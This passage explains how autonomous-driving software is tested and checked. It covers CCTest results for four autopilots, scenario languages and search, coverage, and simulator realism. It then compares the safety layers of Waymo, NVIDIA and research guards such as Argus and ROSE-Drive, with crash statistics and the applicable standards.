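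The tests begin with distances from 0 to 320 metres in 40-metre steps, and include the critical values. If the result changes from waiting to going between two neighbouring distances, the program adds tests between them.

### What four autopilots did

Li and colleagues tested Apollo, Autoware and the autopilots supplied with two driving simulators, Carla and LGSVL. Of the 14,506 tests they ran, 3,962 (27%) revealed a defect. "Violations" in the table means breaking a traffic rule without a crash, for example by stopping inside the junction.

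| Autopilot | Merging | Changing lanes | Crossing at a yield sign | Crossing at a traffic light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 8 crashes in 1,002 tests | 15 crashes, 667 software failures and 212 blocked lanes in 2,688 | 500 violations in 903 | 17 violations in 61 |
| Autoware | 176 crashes in 979 | No defects in 381 | 8 crashes and 321 violations in 849 | 10 violations in 60 |
| Carla | 102 crashes in 1,137 | 209 crashes in 1,191 | 84 crashes and 348 violations in 910 | No defects in 56 |
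| LGSVL | 495 crashes in 1,569 | 179 crashes in 1,707 | 129 crashes and 429 violations in 960 | 53 violations in 53 |

The program adds tests where behaviour changes, which is where most of the defects are, so the percentages do not measure how dangerous each autopilot is.

Apollo's software failures happened when the car was already moving into the next lane and could no longer find a feasible plan. At yield signs, it often drove into the junction and then stopped or crept there while the other car passed. At traffic lights, it did not account for how long the light would stay yellow. The tests allowed five seconds between the start of yellow and green for the side road, and the junction was 24 metres long. Apollo set off every time, although it covers only 20 metres in five seconds from a standstill.

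Autoware had a clean record at changing lanes because it never changed lanes. Its rule for the distance to a car approaching from behind allows for three seconds of driving plus a stopping distance of v²/2, which assumes that the other car brakes at only 1 m/s². At 80 km/h, this comes to 313 metres even if Autoware's own car has stopped, while the critical distances were between 75 and 120 metres. When merging, Autoware often pulled out and then slowed down or stopped, and the arriving car ran into it.

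Carla's autopilot often pulled out when the arriving car was too close. It broke no rules at traffic lights, but at 10 m/s or more it always stopped, even when it had time to cross.

The LGSVL autopilot had the most crashes, 803 of the 1,405. When another vehicle stood about 5 metres beyond the merging point, the LGSVL car sometimes stopped at the edge of the main road and was hit by the arriving car, even when the arriving car had started 320 metres away. At traffic lights, the LGSVL car stopped inside the junction in every test. These tests were strict because the light turned yellow when the car was exactly one stopping distance away, but with enough free road beyond the junction, the car could have driven through in time.

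Li and colleagues conclude that their results favour traditional design for decisions, with AI used only for perception. The tests are weak evidence for this because they didn't compare traditional planners with learned ones. The Autoware fault lies in an ordinary formula, and Li and colleagues themselves suggest that some of the anomalies may come from sloppy design. A follow-up, *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots Using CCTest* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025), tests systems in which AI also makes the decisions.

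### A crash between two safe results

All eight of Apollo's merging crashes happened with the arriving car at the same starting distance. Apollo was waiting at the yield sign, and the main road had a limit of 80 km/h. A car at that speed needs 59.5 metres to stop, so anything further away should have been safe to pull out in front of. The results around the crashes were:

| Arriving car's starting distance | Front vehicle at 0 m | At 5 to 30 m | At 35 to 85 m | At 90 to 320 m |
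|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 m | Waits | Waits | Waits | Waits |
| 90 m | Waits | Merges safely | Waits | Hits the arriving car |
| 95 m | Waits | Merges safely | Merges safely | Merges safely |

In the row for 90 metres, Apollo merged safely when it had little room ahead but crashed when it had plenty. At the speed limit, the arriving car needs about four seconds to cover 90 metres. Apollo stood still for that time, then pulled out just as the other car reached the merging point, hitting it in the side. It could have avoided the crash by going at once or waiting a moment longer.

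The first round of tests, which placed the arriving car at distances 40 metres apart, did not reveal this. Apollo always waited when the car was 80 metres away, and at 120 metres it either waited or merged safely. The crashes appeared only when the program tested more closely spaced distances in the interval where Apollo changed from waiting to merging.

Random driving would find this crash slowly. Suppose a simulated car makes such a merge, with a clear road ahead, once every 100 miles, and the other car is equally likely to be anywhere within 320 metres. The dangerous band is less than 10 metres wide, so at most about 3% of these merges would end in a crash, or about one every 3,200 miles. A company that simulates billions of miles would certainly find it. But the crash report alone would not show that Apollo behaves safely when the other car is 5 metres closer or further away, which points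 to a timing fault. Failures that depend on more conditions are much harder to find by chance. If three independent quantities must each fall within a 3% band, only about one attempt in 37,000 meets all three conditions.

### Describing scenarios and searching them

Engineers can describe scenarios in a specialized language instead of placing every vehicle by hand. Scenic, which ScenicProver builds on, is a probabilistic language, so one program describes a family of scenes. For the braking car, a program could place an obstacle 40 to 80 metres ahead, make the road wet in a fifth of the runs and require that nothing hide the obstacle from the camera. Scenic then samples a matching scene for each run. Engineers can change one line to generate thousands of new tests, and others can read the program to see which situations the tests include.

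A search can use the result of each run to choose the next one. It needs a score, often called robustness, for how close a run came to breaking the specification. For □ (d ≥ 0), the score is the smallest distance to the obstacle during the run. If the car stops 5 metres away in one run and 19 centimetres away in another, the search tries more starting positions like the one in the second run. *Specification-Based Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2023) presents AVUnit, which combines such scores with measures of coverage. The paper reports 19 kinds of problems in Apollo and concludes that Apollo performs poorly at complex junctions and when changing lanes, which agrees with Li and colleagues' results.

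These searches work well if the score worsens gradually as the scenarios get closer to a dangerous one. Apollo's merging crashes are hard to find this way, because the car waits when the arriving car starts at either 80 or 85 metres. The score may then be the same in both runs, which would not guide the search towards 90 metres.

### What coverage can mean on an open road

For ordinary software, test coverage can be measured as the share of the program's lines that the tests have executed. Sifakis and Harel point out that no similar measure exists for an autonomous system, because nobody has a complete list of requirements and possible scenarios. A claim of "95% coverage" is therefore meaningless without a list of what the 95% refers to.

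Testers can shorten the list of tests by treating similar situations as equivalent. Three cars driving behind one another in a lane affect each other in the same way on any straight road, so one test may cover many such situations if the distances and speeds are close enough. Li and colleagues go further and divide every journey into stretches of road, merges and crossings. They rely on Bozga and Sifakis's theorem to claim that a car that handles each of these safely will also safely handle a journey made up of them.

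They also assume that a car which can go safely in one situation can go safely whenever it has more room. If so, passing a few critical tests would make an enormous number of easier ones unnecessary. But the study found that this is often false. Apollo waited safely at the critical distance of 59.5 metres but crashed at 90 metres. When it approached the merge at 15 m/s, it usually went ahead of cars 65 to 80 metres away but waited for cars 90 to 150 metres away. For an autopilot like this, the tests cover only the situations that the engineers tried.

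The study also tested few situations. Every test had at most one arriving car and one vehicle in front, and none included a roundabout or four-way junction.

### What a pass supports

If a new version of Apollo passed all these tests, that would be good evidence that engineers had fixed the known faults, and much better evidence than passing the same number of randomly chosen merges. It would not give a crash rate, because the tests consist of deliberately difficult moments, while the calculation of how many failure-free hours are needed to demonstrate a given failure rate applies to normal driving. Random samples from a Scenic program give a probability of failure, but only for the mixture of situations the program describes.

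The result would also apply to only one timing of the software. To make runs repeatable, Li and colleagues changed Autoware so that its modules always run in a fixed order, and switched off Apollo's option to run several tasks at once. In a real car the timing varies. At 80 km/h, the arriving car travels 2.2 metres during a delay of a tenth of a second, which could be enough to turn a safe merge into a crash.

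The most basic check on a simulator is to compare its physics with a real car's. The LGSVL car stops from 20 m/s in 5 metres, an average deceleration of 40 m/s², or about four times the force of gravity. If the braking car relied on this stopping distance and started to brake 5 metres from the obstacle, it would hit the obstacle at 18.7 m/s. Carla's autopilot brakes at an average of 15.6 m/s² from 5 m/s, which is also more than ordinary tyres can achieve. A system could pass a simulated test entirely because of such brakes, and Li and colleagues accept that results with such unrealistic cars are of limited value.

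Other differences between the simulation and reality are harder to notice. To find them, engineers can replay a recorded drive by giving the simulated car the same commands and comparing its path with the real one. They can also repeat some of the tests on a closed track with soft dummy vehicles, including tests that the car passed easily in simulation. If the real car stops 3 metres later than the simulated one, every simulated stop with less than 3 metres to spare is in doubt. Once cars are on the road, another sign of a difference is that a runtime monitor often detects violations that never occurred in simulation.

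A proof can also expose an error in the simulator, as Prebet and colleagues' theorem did with time steps that were too long.

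## Judging the designs used in driverless cars

Researchers can test an open-source autopilot such as Apollo in thousands of simulated merges, but outsiders cannot do this with a commercial driverless car. They have to judge it from company descriptions, crash statistics and experiments on similar research systems. Five questions help with this, and the table answers them for the version of the braking car in which a network measures the distance and a shield checks every action.

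| Question | Answer for the braking car |
|---|---|
| What does the design guarantee? | The car never passes the obstacle. |
| Under which assumptions? | The network overestimates the distance by at most 2 metres, the brakes achieve 5 m/s² and the obstacle stands still. |
| Who checks the assumptions? | Engineers measure the network's error on recorded stops, and a model monitor checks the braking on every drive. |
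| What does the checker share with the learned component? | The distance reading, which comes from the network, so both miss the same obstacles. |
| What happens after an intervention? | The car brakes until the formula permits acceleration again. |

### The layer that checks Waymo's plans

In Waymo's cars, large learned models turn data from cameras, lidar and radar into a planned trajectory. In August 2026, Waymo described a separate layer that checks every trajectory against "hard physics-based constraints and traffic laws" and blocks those that break a limit or risk a collision. Waymo says this layer is also AI-based, with techniques that include reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI.

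A hard limit and a learned classifier give different kinds of guarantee. If the layer evaluates a formula such as the braking car's distance formula, it blocks every acceleration the formula forbids, and only its measurements can be wrong. If a network classifies trajectories as safe or unsafe, it will miss some dangerous ones, and engineers have to measure how many. A layer can also combine the two, for example by enforcing a fixed gap from where a network predicts a cyclist will be in two seconds, but that gap is only as reliable as the prediction. Waymo's description doesn't specify which checks are fixed calculations, so outsiders can credit the layer as a whole with a statistical guarantee at most.

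The layer could still be very useful, because two imperfect components that fail independently can together reach 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. Making this claim for Waymo's cars would require the error rates of both components and evidence that they fail independently. Waymo calls the layer independent, but two separate programs can still use the same list of detected objects and learn from the same recordings. Having three kinds of sensor helps because radar works in fog that blinds a camera, but it helps less if one model interprets all three.

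Waymo has another AI system, the Critic, which detects bad driving in the millions of miles its cars drive each week and in simulation. Waymo built it because it believes the driving software should not evaluate its own performance. The Critic can reveal that an assumption fails on the road, as long as it classifies the result as bad driving.

Recent incidents show that all of this still fails to prevent some violations of traffic law. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles because some had entered closed freeway lanes or failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Three months earlier, Waymo had used police hand signals as an example of what its newer models can interpret.

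Stopped school buses are another problem. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), the American road-safety regulator NHTSA opened an inquiry in November covering 2,895 vehicles. Waymo had already recalled its software over this problem and said the correction was fully deployed by 17 November 2025. But most of the reported incidents happened after that date, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions.

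It is easy to write a rule that the car must stay behind a school bus while the bus has its stop arm out. The validation layer may lack this rule, or it may have the rule but not recognise the stop arm. Engineers would have to add the rule in the first case and improve perception in the second, but the public reports don't show which applies.

### What the crash record shows

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. It compares its number of crashes with the number average human drivers would have over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below come from its published figures.

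| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Injury, at a junction between vehicles | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |

The counts include crashes that other drivers caused. Three serious crashes is a small number to judge from, but chance cannot explain the difference from the human figure. Even the 95% upper limit on the expected number, 7.8, is 13% of that figure.

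*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports an independent analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) of about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. Compared with human drivers, the cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes. The injury figure is almost the same as in Waymo's own analysis, which covered five times the distance. Police-reportable crashes were 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

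The overall figure of 68% depends on the researchers' judgement. Companies report scrapes that most people would never mention to the police, so the researchers had to decide for each crash whether an ordinary driver would have reported it. They judged that ordinary drivers would have reported only 22% of the 736 crashes they examined from all companies.

Waymo notes that its figures for human drivers exclude freeways, that the cities have little snow, and that it adjusts for where its cars drive but not for the time of day. According to Quartz (2026), analysts also point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The record is therefore weak evidence of how the cars would perform elsewhere, and the comparison leaves out freeways, the kind of road involved in the recall over closed lanes.

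Waymo compares its cars with everyone on the road, including drunk and tired drivers, which is a lower standard than an alert, sober driver would set. However, it corrects the human figures for unreported crashes only in the category "any injury", so the human figure for serious crashes is probably too low, which would bias that comparison against Waymo.

Almost half of Waymo's injury crashes are rear-end collisions, the type with the smallest improvement. The table doesn't show which vehicle was behind. If it was usually the other vehicle, some of these crashes may result from cautious braking by Waymo's cars, a problem that a safety layer can make worse. Waymo publishes the official crash report numbers, so researchers can investigate this.

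The record is strong evidence that the whole service, including its maps and choice of roads, causes far fewer injuries than human drivers do. It doesn't show how much the validation layer contributes compared with the learned driver. To measure this, Waymo could collect the trajectories the layer blocks and replay them in simulation with the layer switched off. At an average of 20 mph, three serious crashes in 271.3 million miles correspond to about 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or roughly 20 times the target of 10⁻⁸, although other drivers may have caused some of them.

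### NVIDIA's two stacks in the Mercedes-Benz CLA

NVIDIA's driving software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA runs an end-to-end model beside a classical safety stack, a conventional program with explicit rules. As described, this design resembles the Simplex architecture, with the end-to-end model as the unverified controller.

NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* describes the general scheme, which combines a driving model called Alpamayo with "independent safety checks", redundant hardware and evaluation in simulation. The inspection company TÜV SÜD has certified NVIDIA's development processes. The certificate is evidence that the engineers follow an approved procedure, but it doesn't cover how many dangerous trajectories the safety checks catch, and NVIDIA gives no figure for this. NVIDIA also doesn't explain which sensors and perception networks the checks share with Alpamayo, so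 their independence is only NVIDIA's claim.

The driver's role is better documented. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) lists Mercedes-Benz and NVIDIA among the companies planning "L2++" cars from 2026. Such a car can do all the driving on a city trip, but the driver remains responsible and must watch the road and be ready to take over at once. Much of the safety argument therefore depends on the driver paying attention. IIHS warns that the monotony of supervising such systems tires people, and that many drivers trust them too much.

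Even an alert driver reacts more slowly than a program. At 20 m/s, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 30 metres before starting to brake, and braking takes another 40 metres. The driver can correct a wrong turn, but in a sudden emergency the classical stack has to act alone. Human supervision also makes crash statistics harder to interpret, because a low crash rate could be due to the software or to drivers who corrected it.

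An experiment with the same family of models shows why an architecture diagram is not enough to judge a design. In *Patronus*, Pal (2026) connected Alpamayo 1.5 to a conventional planner in a simulator. The planner lists up to six trajectories and rules out any that fail its safety check, and Alpamayo selects from the rest. If Alpamayo outputs something outside the list, a veto blocks it unless the planner's calculations support it.

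In 36 simulated drives, a total of about 33 minutes, the veto never triggered. The program that reads Alpamayo's answers had converted each one into an option from the list before the veto examined it. The planner had already checked those options, so this wasn't dangerous in itself. But the log would also show no vetoes if Alpamayo had never made a risky request. Engineers can tell the difference by sending bad requests and counting how many the veto stops.

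Pal's system is a research prototype, not the software in the CLA. It ran Alpamayo on a single consumer graphics card, where each answer took 8 to 24 seconds, longer than the 6.4 seconds the model's trajectories cover.

### Checkers that depend on perception

Research teams publish much more about their designs than companies do. Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, attach a rule-based guard to a finished end-to-end network called TFv6. The guard has five rules that limit the throttle, brake and steering, covering obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights, pedestrians, and steering too sharply at speed. If the network's command breaks a rule, the guard replaces it with the closest permitted one.

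The obstacle rule follows Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. For a stationary obstacle, it requires a gap of v²/(2B) plus the distance the car covers before the brakes respond. With the braking car's values and a delay of 0.1 seconds, the required gap at 20 m/s is 42 metres, slightly less than the 42.8 metres given by the distance formula. A shorter gap is enough because the guard normally blocks acceleration when an obstacle is on the path.

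The guard takes detected objects, a map of the scene and the planned path from the network it supervises. It checks only obstacles near that path, and it narrows the area it checks if the network plans to steer around an obstacle. An error in the plan can therefore cause an error in the guard. Radar makes the guard partly independent of the network. In one test, the network mistook a painted wall for open road and drove towards it, but the guard reacted because the radar detected something solid.

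The red-light rule also depends on the perception network's confidence that a light is red. When the classification is uncertain, the guard restricts the car only partly. This avoids abrupt stops but is less cautious than treating every uncertain light as red.

The team tested the guard on Fail2Drive, a set of 100 pairs of short simulated routes with rare hazards. One route in each pair uses familiar objects and layouts, and the other presents the same hazard in an unfamiliar form. Each collision figure is the percentage of routes with that kind of collision.

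| Result | Network alone | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Success on familiar routes | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| Success on unfamiliar routes | 70.7% | 81.3% |
| Collisions with pedestrians | 6.3% | 3.0% |
| Collisions with fixed objects | 15.0% | 7.7% |
| Collisions with vehicles | 4.7% | 3.3% |

The guard helps most where the network has the least experience, but the collision counts are small. The percentages are consistent with 300 runs, which would mean the guard reduced pedestrian collisions from 19 to 9 and vehicle collisions from 14 to 10. The drop in vehicle collisions could easily be chance. The figures for the network alone also come from a public leaderboard, so some of the differences may be due to how the two sets of runs were carried out.

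The guard made the car safer but slower. The share of routes on which the car drove too slowly rose from 72% to 92%, and more runs timed out. The guard can stop a car that is heading into the oncoming lane, but it cannot find another way around the obstacle.

Argus goes further and can replace the whole trajectory. It predicts where everything near the car will be over the next three seconds. If it finds a hazard in four of its last five checks, it takes over from the end-to-end model, plans a path around obstacles and chooses a speed. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *ARGUS* that, if perception and the model of the car's motion are accurate, the car always stays safe or returns to safety.

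They tested this argument by running Argus once with its own camera network and once with exact positions from the simulator. The table gives collisions per kilometre for three end-to-end models on 220 short routes.

| Driving model | Alone | With Argus | With Argus and exact positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 8.23 | 4.31 | 4.19 |
| UniAD | 10.66 | 4.90 | 3.90 |
| VAD | 10.67 | 5.16 | 4.14 |

Argus roughly halved the collisions, which is a large improvement, but the drivers were very poor to begin with. With exact positions, the cars no longer ran stop signs or red lights, but they still had about four collisions per kilometre. Most of the remaining collisions must therefore have causes other than perception.

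The guarantee covers running into a vehicle ahead, but not being hit from the side by another vehicle. The predictions assume that pedestrians keep the same speed and direction. The formula that sets the car's speed also assumes braking at 20 m/s², which ordinary tyres cannot achieve. When the car approaches a stationary vehicle at 20 m/s, the formula sets a target gap of 22.5 metres, but the car needs 40 metres to brake to a stop. Anyone who checks only the assumption about perception would miss this braking problem.

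Computing time is another concern. With its own camera network, Argus needs 0.37 seconds per check and must find a hazard four times before taking over, which takes about 1.5 seconds. A real car with the same hardware would travel 29 metres in that time at 20 m/s.

### Whether rules can replace the learned driver

In *ROSE-Drive*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed parts of a hybrid system to test why a car needs a learned driver if a checker already contains rules for safe driving. The system combines a learned driving model with conventional programs, called skills, for tasks such as merging or passing an obstacle. A vision-language model, which interprets pictures and text together, proposes tasks that suit the situation. A skill can control the speed while the learned model continues to steer, and a safety filter checks the final command.

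They ran each version once on 62 simulated routes:

| Version | Routes completed |
|---|---|
| Full system | 60 |
| Learned model alone | 39 |
| Learned model with added perception and safety filter | 41 |
| Rule-based planner in place of the learned model | 27 |
| Skills control the whole car whenever they are active | 41 |
| Decision trees in place of the vision-language model | 50 |
| Control returns to the learned model without a trial | 55 |

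Replacing the learned driver with rules gave the worst result, even with the same skills and perception. The safety filter and added perception gained only two routes. Most of the improvement came from skills that could complete a manoeuvre, which a filter cannot do by blocking commands.

The result applies to one rule-based planner working with imperfect perception. PDM-Lite, a rule-based driver that receives exact positions from the simulator, completed 92.3% of the 220 routes in the full benchmark, and the hybrid system completed 92.7%. A rule-based planner can therefore drive very well in these simulated situations if it has perfect information, which no real car has. The experiment supports learned driving under imperfect perception, but doesn't prove that every rule-based planner would fail.

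The test also favours the full system. Huang and colleagues had developed it on the same benchmark, and the 62 routes included 18 where the learned model did badly. On routes from this benchmark that they had kept out of development, the average driving score rose only from 97.6 to 97.9 out of 100, because the learned model already did well there. Stronger evidence comes from Longest6, a benchmark they never used for development, where the score rose from 25 to 52 with one learned model and from 22 to 47 with another. All these results come from simulation, and Huang and colleagues don't offer a proof of safety.

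ROSE-Drive also hands back control carefully. After a skill finishes a merge, the learned model drives on trial while the skill remains responsible and can step in again. The skill gives up responsibility only after the car has moved forward as it should or has a good reason to wait. Without this trial, the system completed five fewer routes and had four collisions with vehicles, while the full system had none. Argus uses a simpler rule and returns control after 20 consecutive checks without a hazard. Both designs avoid the rapid switching that occurs when control returns as soon as the danger is over, but only ROSE-Drive tests whether the learned model can carry on from the new situation.

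### What rules and standards require

American rules concentrate on what happens after a car is on the road. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA investigates defects and can require a recall. Companies must report crashes of automated vehicles, but IIHS points out that they don't have to report how many miles the vehicles drove, or whether a person was driving. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, but nobody can calculate a comparable crash rate for companies that don't publish theirs.

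In Europe, a driverless car needs approval before it goes on sale. The European Commission's 2022 regulation lets manufacturers set their own safety target and gives 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour as a guide. That rate is less than half the American one, converted from miles to hours at 20 mph, but ten times the 10⁻⁸ that Sifakis considers necessary. Demonstrating it through road driving only would still take 3 × 10⁷ hours without a death, or 600 million miles, more than twice Waymo's total. Manufacturers therefore have to support their claim with other evidence, such as simulation, track tests and audits of how they develop and monitor the car.

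Developers usually bring this evidence together in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The global rules that a United Nations forum adopted in June 2026 also rely on safety cases. Waymo uses one to decide whether its software is ready for the road, and later checks that decision against the crash record. A safety case can include formal proofs, but its quality depends on whether someone outside the company examines the assumptions.

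Several standards describe what a car's safety argument should cover. ISO 26262 deals with faults in the car's electronics and software. A neural network can misread an image without any such fault, so ISO 21448 covers dangers that arise when a system works as designed but doesn't perform well enough. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies to AI components in road vehicles. Under it, developers should set safety requirements for the component, use suitable training and test data, and provide evidence that the component meets the requirements. None of these standards sets a maximum error rate for detecting pedestrians or requires a formal proof about a neural network.

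ISO 26262 gives engineers a reason to build hybrid designs, because it lets them place the strictest requirements on the checker instead of the learned driver. To do so, they must show that the two are sufficiently independent and that no single cause is likely to make both fail. This works best if the checker is a small conventional program, because engineers know how to verify one. If the checker is also learned, as parts of Waymo's validation layer appear to be, the manufacturer must also show that its training data was suitable and how often it misses a dangerous plan.
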